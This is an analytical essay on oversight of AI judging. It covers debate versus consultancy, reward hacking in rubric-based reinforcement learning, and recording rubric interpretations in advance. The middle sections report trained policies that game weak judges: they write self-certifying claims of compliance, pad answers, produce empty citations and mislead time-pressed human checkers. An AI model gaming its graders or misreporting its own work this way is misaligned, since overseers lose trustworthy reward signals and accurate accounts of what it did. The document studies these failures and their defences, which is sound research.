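Suttle and Lillis could not test whether hearing both sides leads to better verdicts, because their cases have no agreed answers. Research on AI debate does test this, mostly with questions that have known answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in short statements, with a person deciding which gave the most true and useful information. They hoped this would let people supervise AI on tasks too complicated to judge directly. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. An honest debater needs to point out only one false step, and the judge can then check that step alone.

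Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But the consultants in those studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text that a question was about, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the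 text. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles in which nothing was hidden. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique helped as much as a full exchange with rebuttals. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a judge benefits from a critic only if it checks the critic's claims.

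People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% among those with a single consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than consultancy did.

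The AI judges in the 2026 experiment gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other proprietary models showed no clear change. These judges were usually right before the debate, so they had little room to improve. But when the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, even though one advocate was truthful.

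Presentation can still affect people when both sides speak. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people read a debate between two models about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to information introduced early. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

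Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may partly reflect how difficult the stories were, rather than speaking order alone, because each of the four stories had a fixed order. The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

An opponent can also exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer with a critic than with the solutions alone. But in early runs, the critic learned to write long critiques and won on almost all problems because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

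### From questions of fact to questions of meaning

Much of the benefit of debate comes from giving the judge something to check. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it fail. In our dispute, an opponent could show that one of the three sources doesn't support its claim, or that a claim the author calls undisputed is contested. An opponent should help the judge with these questions of fact.

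The judge has less to check if both sides agree on the facts and disagree only about what "adequate" requires. Neither side is lying, so the difficulty of defending a lie favors neither. The judge already has the full criterion, so an advocate has no hidden passage to quote, but may know what report writers usually mean by the word. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

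An opponent can still improve the discussion by supplying the canons that favour the other reading, and can also catch an advocate using a word in two senses. Suppose the author calls the two unsourced claims common knowledge under the evidence criterion, then calls them original findings under a criterion for originality. The opponent can ask which they are. That question would defeat a case that depends on the ambiguity, but not one that consistently defends the lenient reading.

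The debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions come closest to a dispute over meaning, because they too lack an agreed answer. When both debaters wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its judgments, compared with 78% when it heard a single consultant. Carro and colleagues (2025) suspect that the judge's own beliefs explain much of this consistency, and some of the dilemmas may not have been very difficult. An opponent may therefore make a judge more consistent without making it fairer. A judge that always preferred the strict reading of "adequate" would look just as consistent, but it would reject an author's sound case for the lenient reading.

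Whoever runs the grading could reduce differences in skill by having the same model argue both readings. This would also give an opponent to students and other authors who have none. But in the same 2025 experiment, all four debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, so a model that favours the strict reading might argue less effectively for the lenient one.

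The two sides could also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has advisers narrow a disagreement to the point that decides it, so that a weak judge needs to check only that point. In our case, the two sides could agree on which claims have sources and which are contested, so the judge would only have to decide whether "adequate" lets an undisputed claim go without a source. There would be fewer opportunities for rhetoric, but the judge couldn't answer that question by rereading the report.

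Researchers can still test what changes the judge's answer. They could have two advocates swap speaking order and the readings they defend over many reports, while keeping the substance of the arguments the same. They would count how often the judge changes its reading. They could then add a new, relevant reason for one reading, such as evidence of how writers in the field normally use sources. A judge that is persuadable in the right way would keep its reading through the swaps and reconsider it when given the new reason.

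## Models that learn to exploit loose readings in training

During training, a model answers prompts, a judge scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After several hundred rounds, the model can come to depend on a weakness in how the judge reads the criteria, even though nobody has argued for that reading in a debate or an appeal.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

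Training needs a single number for each answer, so the software has to combine the judge's verdicts on the separate criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, use this formula:

R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe what an answer should do. Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns credit for each fault it avoids. Without negative weights, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

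Suppose a policy is learning to write analytical reports. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to a clear conclusion, 3 to adequate evidence for the main claims and 2 to a discussion of limitations. A report that has only a clear conclusion earns a reward of 0.5. If the report also says that "research consistently supports these findings" but names no research, a judge that reads the evidence criterion loosely, giving credit for less than the wording requires, may accept that sentence as adequate evidence. The reward then rises to 0.8.

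A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training reinforces an answer more strongly when its advantage is larger. If seven of eight reports earn 0.5 and the one with the empty sentence earns 0.8, the advantages are −0.38 for the seven and +2.65 for the one. The advantages would be the same if the loose reading had added only 0.03 to the reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

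A report that cited real research would also earn 0.8, and training would reinforce it just as strongly. But the empty sentence is easier to write, so the policy will probably produce it sooner and more often, and each reward makes it more likely. The rubric usually isn't in the policy's input, and the policy can learn this behavior without any information that a judge exists.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

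Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, and the weak judge on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 20% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4%.

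Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. To measure how much of the policy's apparent progress was false, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check:

Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

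If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. The researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These wrote better answers by the panel's standards, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

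HealthBench is a separate check because physicians wrote its criteria and GPT-4.1 did the grading. The policy trained in medicine with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore produced some real improvement, but it ended before the halfway point.

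The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than the increase. A judge that makes random errors will newly credit some criteria by mistake at every check, which could account for much of the initial 39%. The rate could also have risen only because the policy ran out of genuine improvements, so errors made up a larger share of the new credits. But in that case the HealthBench score should have levelled off rather than fallen.

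Some of the 15–28% may also come from criteria that have two reasonable readings, with the panel using the stricter one. When the researchers compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, the three panel members scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement (macro-F1) and the strong training judge scored 80. The panel was no closer to the experts than the judge it was checking. The weak judge scored 74 to 76, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for its results.

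### Three kinds of loose reading

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the panel and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented.

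| Type | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36% | Cites a source and explains why it is reliable | A source with no explanation |
| Implicit content counted as stated | 35% | States that the sample was too small for firm conclusions | "The study had 12 participants" |
| Near miss | 29% | Gives evidence that the policy reduced crime | Evidence that crime fell |

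The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A better judge of this kind seems to make the same types of error less often. The errors may come more from the task of checking prose against criteria than from the weaknesses of any one model.

An advocate could try to defend all three kinds of reading, but with different chances of success. Giving full credit for half of a compound criterion would be hard to defend, because the grading instructions told every judge to require all the parts, except in lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. The case of the 12 participants is more debatable, since a reader who knows statistics would draw the conclusion without help. This resembles our author's argument that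 nobody needs a source for what the whole field accepts.

The analysis can't show how many of the 53,447 cases are debatable in this way, because the prompt stated that the judge "was fooled" and asked GPT-5.4 to explain why. It didn't include the option to answer that the judge's reading was reasonable.

*MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges sometimes gave high scores on a criterion even when the required information or action was completely missing from the answer, which it calls vacuous credit. It also found that the training reward could rise while scores from a panel of stronger judges fell.

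### When the rubric itself has gaps

A judge that applies every criterion correctly still can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. When the panel's three judge models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

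The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria that rewarded content and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, on those that required avoiding it. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead, and a policy can satisfy many of the listed items just by writing more.

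These figures probably overstate the harm, because the judges without a rubric still had instructions that favoured the original model's shorter answers. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but it did not fix the rubric. The rubric's flaw is a different problem from loose reading, and defining "adequate evidence" precisely would not solve it, because a policy could cite a source for every claim and still fill the report with irrelevant claims.

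### Answers that vouch for themselves

Training can teach a model to convince its graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and tested them on difficult reading and programming questions. The models got no better at the tasks, but people checking their answers under a time limit accepted more of the wrong ones. With AI judges, the nearest equivalent is self-certification, in which a model claims in its answer to have met the criteria.

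In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. Early in the work, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The team fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human experts, which made it harder to mislead. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring responses to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation and to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. An answer earned a reward only if it met every criterion, so one self-praising statement could lose it the whole reward. They report that this solved the problem, but they give only examples as evidence, not counts.

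Two of their examples go beyond bare assertion. Asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy trained without the two extra criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, such as mentioning the number 5 and including a vegetable. In the other, a user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the ordinary judge used too many, added a tally that reached five by counting "!!!" as one item and "!!" as another, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The tally implies a very generous reading of "5 exclamation points", but it may also have been a confused attempt at correction. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge also broke the limit, with ten exclamation marks, but didn't discuss them.

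Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on self-praise in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an ordinary judge and a second judge that added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature. When the feature was self-praise, which included declarations of compliance, the habit took hold only at step 460 on medical questions and step 478 on instruction following. Models learned other features sooner, using particular words by step 91 or 116 and ending medical answers with a kindly phrase by step 68.

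The delay seems to have occurred because self-praise tended to come with a low score from the ordinary judge, which offset the bonus. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in answers that did the task well as in the rest. Once the policy had learned to praise itself, its HealthBench score fell to 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. Because the researchers added the bonus themselves, the experiment shows that policies learn to praise themselves when self-praise is rewarded, but not how often an ordinary judge rewards it.

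In one experiment, models learned to earn high marks by claiming that their answers met the rubric, though nobody had planted anything to encourage this. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600 of one run, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of answers as claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When one prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model claimed that its answer contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A policy trained by another method wrote out actual formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

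The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score for the whole run fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently notice missing content when it had to look for it. The original instructions had asked only for a list of true-or-false verdicts, without explanations. Part of the fall may reflect stricter grading, since the researchers regraded only the flagged answers and can't say how much an honest answer would have lost under the new instructions.

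The policy may have picked up the habit before the judge rewarded it. It had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. If some of those answers included claims about their own quality, later training could have amplified the habit. The other policy learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on the policy's own drafts, rather than from finished answers, and the same search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. But removing the instruction to maximise the score did not make the imitating policy's answers honest. It learned instead to write outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and the judge gave these full marks as well.

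Self-certification also depends on the reward used in training. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted it in several policies' answers to 541 instruction-following prompts. One policy ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly claimed compliance. Each of the others did this in at most 23 answers, with at most two explicit claims. The first policy also broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, largely because of text it added around its answers, and some of its claims of compliance may well have broken these rules themselves.

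None of this is lobbying for a reading, because a claim like "The response meets the rubric criteria" gives a judge no reason to prefer one meaning of "adequate" to another. The claim may lower the judge's acceptance threshold, as supportive explanations did in JUPE, or the judge may take it as evidence. Researchers could measure its effect by deleting it and regrading the rest of the answer under the same instructions.

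Policies may have had little opportunity to learn better arguments. Most see only the prompt, and the rubric changes with each prompt, so they can't quote a criterion or dispute its wording. A general claim of compliance suits any rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, however, the criteria came from the user's instructions, which the policy could read, and its answers went through the requirements one by one. A policy trained with the rubric in view might learn more specific arguments. Only a couple of examples support this so far, whereas several training runs have measured how policies benefit from loose readings.

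### Making a loose reading less profitable

The simplest defence is a better judge, but better judges can be too expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per word, for periodic checks. In the ordinary medical run, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

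Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. If half the criteria are dropped each time, a trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing in about half of the steps, while an answer that is better on many criteria still does well. Dropout doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a criterion, because the average advantage keeps the same proportions, but it makes the reward for a single trick less reliable. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

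The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B, on test questions from outside the training set:

| | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

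Across three model sizes, dropping criteria raised scores late in training by at most 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, so it mainly slows the decline. In science, stopping the ordinary run near its peak, at about step 200, would have given a much better model than dropout produced by the end.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score doesn't show when to do so. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric, and the software measures how much less probable those same answers are under the policy without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In the four main runs, the measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within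 100 steps of the panel's peak.

Dropout also has a weakness when criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria all reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together in only one training step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that always drops similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair the wording of the criteria before training starts, whereas dropout leaves it unchanged. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a rubric for a prompt, then an attacker writes a bad answer that earns full marks. An independent judge must confirm that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then rewrites the rubric, and the system keeps the new version only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the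 changes. This continues for up to seven rounds. In one of their examples, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence without saying what the definition had to contain, so a wrong definition passed. The repaired criterion stated what convergence means.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.09% of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. The attacks seem to matter, because the figure was only 72.80% when the system revised rubrics against answers that were not written to exploit them. In training, RubricArmor's rubrics produced the best policy in 13 of 15 settings.

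This method works well when everyone would agree that the attacking answer is bad, but less well when a criterion has two reasonable readings. Suppose the attacker submits a report that leaves two undisputed claims without a source. If the independent judge considers this a serious defect, the repaired rubric will adopt the strict reading of "adequate evidence". If it doesn't, the attack fails and the criterion stays ambiguous. When the rubric adopts the strict reading, a model has made that choice, so people should review it before they lock the rubric and begin training.

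## Fixing the interpretation before seeing the submissions

The people who run a grading scheme can decide what "adequate evidence" requires, and write it down, before any report arrives. An author with three sources for five claims can still write to the judge, but the meaning of "adequate" is already settled.

### The argument for deciding first

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

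1. Someone who chooses a reading without knowing the submissions cannot choose it to favour one of them.
2. Once the reading is on record, other people can see when a judge departs from it.
3. An advocate therefore has less to gain by arguing about what the criterion means.

Fixing the interpretation before seeing the submissions is a safeguard only to the extent that the people choosing it can't predict who will benefit, and they often know what kinds of submission to expect. A consultancy that always footnotes every claim, for example, can push for a strict reading of a sourcing criterion years before it sees a rival's report. In one experiment based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", people chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally. This increased their concern for fairness and their support for protecting the worst-off.

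An auditor can detect departures from the recorded interpretation only if it is specific and the judge explains how it reached its verdict. A standard such as "evidence must suffice for the purpose" is too vague to check a verdict against. If the record requires a source for every contested main claim, and the judge has to list those claims and their sources, an auditor can find a wrong verdict in minutes.

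We can conclude only that the advocate has less to gain. Our author can still point out a source the judge missed, and should be able to. A supportive explanation may also still lower the judge's acceptance threshold, as it did in JUPE, where no criterion was ambiguous. Judges also sometimes drop a reading they have been given. After an annotator cited a narrower rule, GPT-5.1 approved hateful posts that its instructions plainly covered. None of the studies of fixed readings described below has an advocate address the judge, so we don't yet know how well a fixed reading withstands lobbying.

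### Evidence from human evaluators

People often adjust their criteria to suit a choice they already prefer. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which people who judged others by their social group picked out criteria that were more acceptable to justify the decision.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found something similar in hiring for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. An applicant's gender affected how evaluators read the criteria. It changed how important they considered toughness and communication skills, in a way that favoured men, but not how they rated the applicant on either quality. When evaluators had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

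In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the first of the 2005 experiments, combined with a later one, on a much larger sample. The original pattern did not replicate and partly reversed. Male evaluators favoured women, especially if the researchers had made them feel objective, and participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to shift the criteria in women's favour. Tierney and colleagues suspect that people who had taken part in similar studies were trying not to look sexist. Evaluators may therefore still adjust criteria to fit their preferences, even though those preferences differ from the ones in the original study. The team did not rerun the experiment on prior commitment, so that result still rests on one small study.

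Better evidence comes from a different subject. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole's 2019 dissertation, tested whether people judge research methods by the results they produce. Participants read about studies comparing day care with care at home. One study assigned children at random and another used statistical matching. According to Tierney and colleagues, participants who had not committed to a view of which method was more valid rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs. Participants who committed to a view before seeing any results did not show this bias. Ebersole registered the prediction in advance and used a large sample.

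Tierney and colleagues also analysed parents and would-be parents who believed home care was better but used, or expected to use, day care. These people had reason to hope day care would do well, yet they favoured the method that supported their belief in home care. This case is more relevant to an AI judge, which gains nothing from the verdict but has prior beliefs that can affect it.

A person who has committed to a standard may also feel bound by it, or embarrassed to abandon it. We can't assume the same of a language model, for which a commitment is just more text in the prompt. The human studies are therefore better evidence that drafters should decide on an interpretation early than that an AI judge will stick to it.

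### Rewriting a rule until interpreters agree

One way to fix a reading is to rewrite the criterion so that reasonable interpreters reach the same verdict. He and colleagues state the aim as a formula:

C* = arg min over C of [ max over s of D(s) + λΩ(C) ]

C is a possible wording of the rules, s is a case, and D(s) is the entropy measure of disagreement about that case. Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable wording, such as text that is too long or too far from the original, and λ sets its weight. The best wording minimizes the sum of the disagreement on its most disputed case and the weighted penalty.

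The experiment used a simpler target, the average disagreement over a set of cases, measured as entropy. He and colleagues took the five rules on which Qwen2.5-32B's judgments varied most across the 12 interpretive strategies. For each rule, they showed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, three conversations on which the strategies had split almost evenly and asked it for ten rewrites. The larger model then used all 12 strategies to apply each rewrite to a separate set of conversations, and the rewrite with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. They stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round improved the average by less than 0.01. In a second version, they trained the smaller model with GRPO, rewarding it for rewrites that produced agreement and stayed close to the original text.

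These are the best rewrites, with their average entropy on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
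| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in these five. That seems generous, because three of the rewrites replace a duty to do something with a ban. For example, a reply about a spreadsheet doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either. The rewrite produces agreement by adopting the more lenient reading. He et al. themselves point out that, for this rule, forbidding approval is different from requiring denunciation.

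The same procedure could turn "adequate evidence" into "every main claim cites a source" or into "every contested main claim cites a source". Both would bring the entropy close to zero, and nothing in the procedure favors one over the other. He et al. list this as a limitation, because judges can agree on a reading that the rule's author didn't intend. People should therefore choose the reading first, then use the rewriting to find words that convey it.

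The switch from the worst case to the average also matters for lobbying. Most ordinary chats raise no difficulty under any of these rules, so a rewrite can do very well on average and still leave a few cases open to different interpretations. Interested parties are likely to bring those cases.

### Prescribing a way of reading

The organisers can also leave the criterion unchanged and tell every judge how to interpret it. He and colleagues tested this on the five rules that most divided their panel of five models. The models judged 5,000 conversations without guidance and then under each of the 12 strategies. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without guidance. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did with a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit.

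Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot because there are fewer readings to draw on. Suppose 12 interpreters split 9–3, which gives an entropy of 0.81. If a new instruction excludes six of the nine, the remaining interpreters split 3–3 and the entropy rises to 1. The experiment supports the weaker but still useful claim that guidance usually helps.

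Prescribing a strategy for interpreting criteria rules out some of an advocate's arguments. If judges must stick to the plain words, our author can't appeal to what the criterion's designer wanted. But if judges must follow the criterion's purpose, both sides will argue about what that purpose is, so for this criterion it is more direct to record the reading itself.

The strategy is more useful as a fallback for questions the record leaves open, and it works better if the organisers write down why they chose the reading. Courts can consult the debates and drafts behind an unclear statute, but He et al. note that the lists of principles used to train AI models come with no such history.

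### Locking a checklist

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a scoring system that fixes much more than a single phrase. A language model first converts a human rubric into a bundle containing traits to grade, a checklist, descriptions of each score level (anchors), and rules about what counts as evidence. The model is instructed to act as a compiler of the rubric and not to invent a new scoring system.

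The software then saves the bundle, which applies to every submission in the task. It also computes the bundle's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash shows only that the bundle has not changed since the hash was computed. To prove to outsiders that the interpretation came before the submissions, the organisers would also have to publish the hash before the deadline.

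When a text comes in, the software numbers its sentences. The judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence for its marks. For a narrow item, such as whether the essay states a position, it must quote a sentence word for word, and the software checks that the quotation appears in the text. For organisation or argument, it can cite a paragraph. If an item is hard to support with a quotation, the judge lowers its stated confidence or refers the text to a person.

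A trait's initial score is the sum of its marks divided by the maximum possible, converted to the rubric's scale. For example, five items with marks of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 6 out of 10, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 texts with human scores adjusts the results to match how strictly humans grade.

Hong and colleagues show the process on a sixth-grade essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent volunteers overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave full marks for a clear position and quoted the sentence that stated it. It gave 1 for explaining how the evidence supports that position. The four traits scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final score was 4, the same as the human score. The statistical model also used the essay's length, which is not in the rubric. Locking a rubric's text therefore doesn't guarantee that only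 the rubric affects the grade.

The researchers measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Task | Rubric in the prompt | Same, adjusted to human severity | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
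|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

RULERS also beat four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of task and judge model, though those methods lacked the statistical adjustment. The last column, the most relevant here, shows results without locking. The judge interpreted the raw rubric afresh for each text, and agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07. The standard errors of the unlocked scores are between 0.02 and 0.05, so no single drop is convincing, though all four scores fell. Locking probably improves accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues neither designed nor tested it for resistance to lobbying.

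Converting a rubric to a checklist can also give different results each time. The researchers ran the conversion three times for each task. Every run for summaries produced 20 items, but the number that required a quoted sentence averaged about 12, with a standard deviation of 7. Each run would have locked in a different standard of proof, and someone with a stake in the grades could run the conversion several times and keep the version they liked. Locking also doesn't fix a vague rubric. Hong and colleagues warn that the bundle may preserve the ambiguity. For example, the checklist could include an item that requires "adequate" evidence.

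### From recorded reading to grade

Suppose the organisers of our invented scheme meet in March, a month before reports are due. They decide that the evidence criterion exists so that readers can check what they might reasonably doubt, and they record this:

- Every contested main claim must cite a source that supports it.
- A claim is undisputed if a standard reference work in the field states it without qualification. Every other claim is contested.
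- The source must be one that a reader can find, with enough detail to locate the passage.
- The judge must quote every main claim and show how it applied these rules to each. The answer is MET only if every contested claim passes.

They add their reason, publish the document and its hash, and wait for the reports. When our author's report arrives, the judge fills in a table:

| Main claim | In a standard reference work? | Source in the report | Result |
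|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Found, supports the claim | Pass |
| 2 | No | Found, supports the claim | Pass |
| 3 | No | Found, supports the claim | Pass |
| 4 | Yes | None | No source needed |
| 5 | Yes | None | No source needed |

The verdict is MET, and the report scores 10 out of 10. If the judge had returned UNMET because two claims had no source, anyone could have seen the mistake by comparing its explanation with the record.

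The organisers could equally have recorded the strict reading, and the report would then have scored 7 out of 10. Our author might think that harsh, but could have read the rule in March and added two citations. Publishing the reading in advance gives authors a chance to comply, which they lose if the judge settles the question while grading.

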